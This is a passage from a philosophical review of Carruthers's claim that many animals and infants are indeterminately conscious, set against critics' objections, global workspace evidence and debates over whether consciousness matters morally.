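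Carruthers rejects both candidates. He says that neither explains what he thinks needs explaining, which is why consciousness gives rise to puzzles about zombies and the like. He also follows the philosopher Saul Kripke in holding that we don't use phenomenal concepts as natural-kind terms. When people say "water", they mean to cover whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in lakes, so a chemist can tell them that some clear liquid isn't water. On this view, someone who thinks "this feel" makes no commitment about underlying natures, so a scientist couldn't correct them in the same way.

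Simon accepts that we don't explicitly intend to refer to a natural kind, but he argues that we may do so anyway. According to "reference magnetism", a theory Theodore Sider has defended, reference can gravitate towards the more natural of the available candidates. Simon adds, again citing Kripke, that something beyond our dispositions must help determine what even ordinary words mean. Nobody has any disposition to add two numbers that are too long to read in a lifetime, yet "plus" has a definite meaning when applied to them. If reference works this way, there is a fact about whether dorrins are conscious, though we may not know it.

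This is a strong reply to the negative argument, which assumes that if our use of a concept doesn't settle where it applies, nothing does. But the reply doesn't guarantee an answer about every animal. If two candidates were equally natural and dorrins had only one of them, Carruthers would be right about dorrins.

Birch's candidate is the core broadcast mechanism of global workspace theory, which he distinguishes in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* from the "consumer systems" that receive the broadcast. He thinks Carruthers was too quick to dismiss the possibility that consciousness is tied to this mechanism and that a wide range of animals determinately share it. On this view, the dorrin would be conscious because it has the mechanism, even though it lacks some consumer systems. Birch claims only that this is a live possibility, not that science has established it.

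Carruthers had already resisted the idea in January 2020, before Birch's paper came out. A commenter on The Brains Blog asked him how many systems have to receive the broadcast, and whether one would be enough. He replied that there is no fact of the matter once the receiving systems differ from those found in mature humans. He had given a reason in his post on the negative argument, where he said that we can't separate the states our phenomenal concepts pick out from their causal roles, including their availability for report and for higher-order thought. This is a little odd for someone who has given up higher-order theory, since it still implies that a creature incapable of higher-order thought can't be definitely conscious.

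Michel agrees with Birch about the double standard, but with Carruthers here. He thinks it is unclear which features of the workspace are essential to consciousness, and how we could test this in animals without already knowing which of them are conscious. He also suspects that attention and working memory, which would make up the core, may come in intermediate forms. Birch's masking experiments might help with the testing, but they would help less with the problem of intermediate forms, since an animal could have half a core mechanism just as it could have half of the human receiving systems.

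Carruthers doesn't seem to have replied to Birch's objections in print, either in "Stop caring about consciousness", which appeared just before Birch's paper in the same 2020 issue of *Philosophical Topics*, or in later work. Five years later, Barcellos cites both papers but has to work out for himself how Carruthers could respond to Birch's dilemma.

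## Objections from human brains, infants and ethics

Carruthers accepts global workspace theory for human adults and argues that it doesn't settle whether dorrins or bees are conscious. Several critics apply the same reasoning to human beings, including babies, and even to small parts of an adult's brain. If Carruthers can't accept the results, the reasoning is flawed, whatever the truth about bees.

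Michel starts with the bee, whose brain is the size of a sesame seed. A brain that small has little room for broadcast on the human scale, but a signal might still occasionally spread among a few of its systems. Carruthers says there is no fact of the matter about whether the bee is then conscious. But human brains are full of equally limited broadcasts, including some in the visual system that guides movement, whose workings Carruthers regards as deeply unconscious.

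If it is a fact that human brain systems outside the main workspace are unconscious, Michel asks why the same reasoning doesn't give a definite verdict on the bee. If it isn't, there is no fact about whether anything in the human mind happens unconsciously, and global workspace theory loses its evidence, which comes from comparing conscious with unconscious perception. People's reports can't settle the question, because only the main workspace has access to the systems we use to think about our own minds. A person whose movement system had a small experience of its own would still say she felt nothing.

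The positive semantic argument suggests a reply, which Michel's review doesn't discuss. Carruthers's test relies on dispositions to judge. A person has these dispositions, and they never lead her to judge that the contents of her movement system are like *this*, so those contents are definitely unconscious. A bee has no such dispositions, so the test gives no result for it. On this account, two identical small broadcasts could differ in status merely because one is in a person and the other in a bee. That is consistent, but Carruthers would have to explain why a person's failure to pick out a content counts against its being conscious when a bee's failure doesn't.

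### How strong the evidence is

Michel also doubts that global workspace theory has enough support to justify such a surprising conclusion about animals. He grants that Carruthers has answered the worry that activity at the front of the brain reflects only the demands of reporting. But he says Carruthers never mentions a more important worry. To make an image invisible, experimenters usually weaken its signal until people can barely discriminate it from anything else. When the image is visible, its signal is stronger and people can do much more with it, so the wide spread of brain activity might go with the stronger signal and better performance instead of consciousness.

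Carruthers's favorite experiments show the same image on every trial, but that doesn't obviously solve this problem, because people can presumably discriminate the image better when they notice it. A better experiment would keep performance equal while awareness varied. Blindsight makes this possible, since experimenters can weaken an image on a patient's good side until she does no better with it than with one on her blind side. Michel cites a 2011 study of blindsight in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues concluded that the activity associated with awareness reflects more than better performance. So the theory may survive this objection, but most of the evidence for it doesn't rule the objection out. Birch's proposal to mask stimuli for bees faces the same difficulty.

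In a much larger test, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) compared predictions from the two theories. Supporters of both helped design the experiments and agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and how to interpret the outcomes. The 256 participants looked at images that stayed on the screen for varying lengths of time. All the images were clearly visible, so the test did not compare seen with unseen images. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with functional MRI, with sensors for the brain's magnetic fields, and with electrodes inside the skull.

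Some results agreed with global workspace theory. Information about what people saw reached part of the frontal cortex, and frontal areas synchronised with early visual areas in a way that depended on what was in view. But workspace theorists had also predicted that the workspace would ignite again when the image vanished, since the person's experience changes then too, and in general it didn't. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some features of what people consciously saw. Integrated information theory also made a prediction that failed, since areas at the back of the brain didn't stay synchronised as it predicted.

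Poor instruments are unlikely to explain the missing ignition. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later discussion of how scientists measure consciousness, the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared, and other areas responded when it vanished. The consortium declined to call either theory refuted, and workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

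On Carruthers's theory, ignition makes human consciousness all-or-nothing. If experience can change without ignition, he has less reason to think that a neural threshold separates conscious from unconscious states. As Barcellos notes, Carruthers describes the workspace mainly in cognitive terms and doesn't identify consciousness with a particular pattern of neural activity. He could therefore reply that global broadcast might occur without the prefrontal signal that the experimenters looked for, but he would then need other evidence that broadcast has a sharp threshold.

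In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out plans to test the two theories on monkeys and mice. Their co-authors include Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of workspace theory. On Carruthers's view, such experiments can show how information spreads through a mouse's brain, but not which of the mouse's states are conscious.

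### Other adults

Workspace theorists have long used evidence from animals. Black points out that Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main defenders, relies heavily on animal studies and says that many animals share our workspace. Baars also thinks that animals are conscious. Black complains that Carruthers doesn't explain why he interprets the theory so differently from the people who developed it. If only uniquely human capacities can identify the workspace, much of the usual evidence no longer supports the theory.

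Black also argues that Carruthers's reasoning would eliminate facts about human consciousness. Adults' cognitive, perceptual and motor capacities vary between individuals and across cultures, so your brain may broadcast information to a slightly different set of systems from your neighbour's. You know that you are conscious, but if nothing settles how closely a dorrin's workspace must resemble yours for it to be conscious, Black says, the same is true of your neighbour's.

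This goes too far. Black himself reports that in 2018 Carruthers allowed that some minds could be similar enough to ours to count as conscious on any reasonable weighting of the similarities. Carruthers thought that few animals, if any, would qualify, but your neighbour surely does. His positive argument also requires certain dispositions to judge, and she has them. Barcellos replies that people's dispositions may vary with culture or innate background. They may, but it would take a lot of variation to make it unsettled whether your neighbour has experiences.

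Black has a better case when he turns to people who can't tell us about their experiences. Patients with total locked-in syndrome aren't a problem for Carruthers, because they may have ordinary adult minds and lack only the means to express them. Young children and patients in a minimally conscious state are harder for him, because they lack some of the capacities of an ordinary adult mind. Dehaene thinks a critical test of any theory of consciousness is whether it helps scientists tell a vegetative state from minimal awareness. Black concludes that a satisfactory theory must apply to all humans, even if it doesn't apply to other animals.

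He proposes to identify the workspace by capacities that humans share with many animals, and he uses introspection to decide which ones matter. Carruthers holds that phenomenal concepts are not conceptually connected to concepts of what a mental state does. Black thinks this is only half right, because even if the full facts about a creature's functions might not entail that it is conscious, knowing that it is conscious does tell us something about its functions.

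When you look at a half-eaten apple on your desk, you experience its colour, shape and smell as belonging to one thing, and that thing as part of a scene that includes your own body. If you are in pain, the pain moves you to do something about it. Black infers that conscious experience must provide a unified, constantly updated map of a creature in its surroundings, and that the map must be available to the systems that make decisions. It therefore matters more that the map is available for decisions than for speech.

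A dorrin could have a map like this, but Black offers only necessary conditions for consciousness, so the map wouldn't show that the dorrin is conscious. To go further, he relies on scientists finding a perfect correlation between consciousness and some process in the brain. In healthy adults, what reaches decision-making can usually reach speech and reflection too, so evidence from them won't easily show which of these isn't necessary for consciousness.

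Carruthers objected that a narrower workspace wouldn't explain why people find consciousness puzzling. Black answers that a theory of consciousness needn't explain this. Black seems to be right, or at least Carruthers can't easily disagree, since Carruthers accepts that a percept can be conscious without anyone puzzling over it. Requiring only that the percept be *available* for puzzling over would bring back a higher-order condition.

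### Infants

Carruthers accepts part of what Black regards as absurd. Simon reports that Carruthers, in the last chapter of *Human and Animal Minds*, says there is no fact of the matter about the consciousness of infants and severely cognitively impaired people, because they don't have the full human workspace. Many people will find this harder to believe about a newborn than about a bee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have sometimes judged theories of consciousness by what they imply about infants. Carruthers gives intuitions about other creatures little weight, so he can at least say he treats infants and animals alike.

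Simon objects that infants are a problem for Carruthers's premise that consciousness is all-or-nothing. Carruthers introduces the premise as a claim about human mental states in general, which include those of infants. If infants' states are an exception, the premise is false as he states it. If instead their consciousness is all-or-nothing even though there is no fact about whether they have it, his opponents can say the same about their own theories, and he can no longer reject those theories for failing to make consciousness all-or-nothing.

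Simon offers a way to make sense of the second option, which may sound like a contradiction. A concept can be indeterminate without being vague, as "bald" is, if nothing settles which of several sharp meanings it has. Simon has argued that the concept of a conscious creature can't be vague but may be indeterminate in this way. Carruthers could say this about infants, but a supporter of integrated information theory could say the same about other awkward cases.

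Simon's own solution, mentioned above, is to limit the all-or-nothing claim to the states of creatures that are definitely conscious. This removes the conflict, because on Carruthers's view infants aren't definitely conscious. It also preserves an advantage of global workspace theory, whose threshold sorts an adult's states into two groups. And it would give Carruthers an answer to Michel. The movement system belongs to a definitely conscious person, so its contents would have to be either conscious or not.

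The repair doesn't settle when a growing child becomes definitely conscious, and it would be surprising if this happened on a particular day. Carruthers could accept that the timing is indeterminate too. If a parent wants to know whether her baby is in pain, he can tell her a good deal about what the baby perceives and wants, but not about how it feels.

### Sympathy without consciousness

In 1989 Carruthers thought that the lack of conscious experience had drastic moral consequences. He imagined a woman, whom he later named Penelope, with only nonconscious pains in her legs. If you stick a pin in her foot, she groans and tries to stop you, but sincerely says that she feels nothing. Carruthers thought that a doctor at the scene of an accident who knew about her condition shouldn't treat her first just because she was screaming the loudest. He extended this view to animals, saying that a dog's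 broken leg had no rational claim on our sympathy. He called it morally objectionable to relieve animal pain with money that should go to human beings.

Carruthers thought that babies' pains, like animals', were nonconscious, but he didn't want parents to ignore them, because how we respond to a baby affects the person it will become. He compared this to the way parents talk to babies as if they could understand, which helps the babies learn to speak. He considered sympathy for a baby a "useful fiction" and saw no similar reason to keep up the fiction for a calf.

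Carruthers had abandoned this view of animals by 1999, though he still believed that they had no conscious experiences. In *Sympathy and subjectivity*, he argues that the most basic psychological harm is the frustration of a desire. Some patients on morphine report that their pain feels the same as before but no longer bothers them. He reasons that if the feeling remains and nothing bad is happening to them, the pain was bad because they wanted it to stop.

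Carruthers adds that the creature must be aware that it isn't getting what it wants. Suppose a woman leaves Earth forever, and lightning then destroys the statue she had put up to honour her late husband. He thinks this does her no harm, because she will never find out. But an animal that wants to eat and is aware that it isn't eating meets the condition, without needing to think about its own hunger.

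Carruthers invents a man called Phenumb, who never feels satisfaction or disappointment, to show that the feeling of frustration isn't what matters. When a project fails, Phenumb knows that he has failed and still wishes he had succeeded. Carruthers thinks we should obviously sympathise with him. He then argues that Phenumb's awareness of his desire isn't what makes the failure bad, so an animal's frustrated desire can be bad for it in the same way. He now says that Penelope is a poor guide because she is a conscious person who doesn't regard her nonconscious desires as her own.

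Phenumb is a better example than Penelope, but the example doesn't prove quite enough. He sees, hears and feels pain as we do, so our sympathy for him might depend on his being conscious in these other ways. A creature with desires but no experience at all would be a fairer test, and it is much less obvious what we should feel about such a creature.

By 2019 Carruthers no longer said that animals lack conscious experience, but his account of sympathy still didn't require them to have it. In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, he distinguishes sympathy from empathy, which involves imagining another creature's experience from the inside. He thinks ethics shouldn't rest on empathy. In his view, we can sympathise with an animal because we understand, from the outside, what it wants and how it suffers. "Suffering" here has to mean a mental state with certain effects, such as making the animal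 try to escape. In his 2017 talk he said that the moral question is how much minds organised in a given way matter.

Carruthers argues that moral concern need not depend on consciousness. This answers the charge that denying animal consciousness is a way of excusing cruelty, and it means that a baby's distress can matter for the baby's own sake, whether or not there is a fact about how it feels. But it doesn't show that consciousness is morally irrelevant. Simon complains that Carruthers's book establishes only that some *reasonable* moral views do without consciousness, such as the view that we should satisfy preferences. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, can be reasonable too, and the book doesn't argue against hedonism. Carruthers says only that hedonists must accept that there is sometimes no fact about whether an animal's pain is bad.

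Simon had expected a stronger argument, that if a scientist who knows everything about how a salmon's mind works has nothing left to ask about its consciousness, a moral philosopher should have nothing left to ask either. The philosopher François Kammerer has since offered an argument of this sort, drawing partly on Carruthers. He argues that it is indeterminate whether a wide range of beings are conscious, but that moral status can't be so widely indeterminate, because we would then be settling our obligations by arbitrary decisions about words. He concludes that consciousness can't be what makes beings matter morally.

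Leonard Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024), defends the more usual view. Like Black, he thinks our concept of consciousness need not be isolated from what we know about behaviour and the brain. We believe, for example, that people who report an object are usually conscious of it. Beliefs like this could help determine what "consciousness" refers to, much as "a clear liquid that freezes at 0°C" helps determine what "water" refers to. There would then be far fewer creatures for which there is no fact about whether they are conscious.

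Dung doesn't try to prove this account of the concept correct, but he prefers it partly because the alternative would make us give up the idea that consciousness matters morally, which he thinks there are strong reasons to believe. Anyone who accepts Carruthers's account of phenomenal concepts will probably object that Dung is letting ethics settle a question about the mind.

He is more convincing when he says that a *few* borderline cases would do no harm. If you ought to give $10 a month to charity but not a million, there is probably some amount in between for which it is indeterminate whether you ought to give it. Any other basis for moral concern will also have borderline cases, including Carruthers's, since it may be unclear whether a very simple animal has desires. Carruthers has a slight advantage here, because he can let concern increase gradually as desires become more sophisticated,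 whereas he denies that consciousness comes in degrees.

Dung's main evidence that consciousness matters is that we judge felt pain to be far worse than unconscious processing that causes a reflex, and that we use anaesthetics because surgery hurts. Carruthers can accept these judgments. An anaesthetised patient feels nothing, but she also has no active desire for the surgeon to stop, and either could be why the operation is less bad. Dung also appeals to what people think when they are in pain, roughly "whatever this is, this is really bad." But people can think this without knowing what makes the pain bad, and the case of the patients on morphine suggests that it might be the desire for the pain to stop.

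Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, replies that Dung's claim is too weak because it says only that consciousness sometimes contributes to moral importance. Kammerer asks whether a felt pain is much worse than a very similar pain that isn't felt, because the answer would affect how we treat animals. He still thinks widespread indeterminacy is likely, since the brain processes behind human consciousness have many properties and our concept may not single out one of them.

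Carruthers can accept Dung's weaker claim about people. In 1999 he already allowed that Phenumb loses less than the rest of us when a project fails. Most people want what they failed to get and also want the feeling of disappointment to go away, so they have two frustrated desires while Phenumb has only one.
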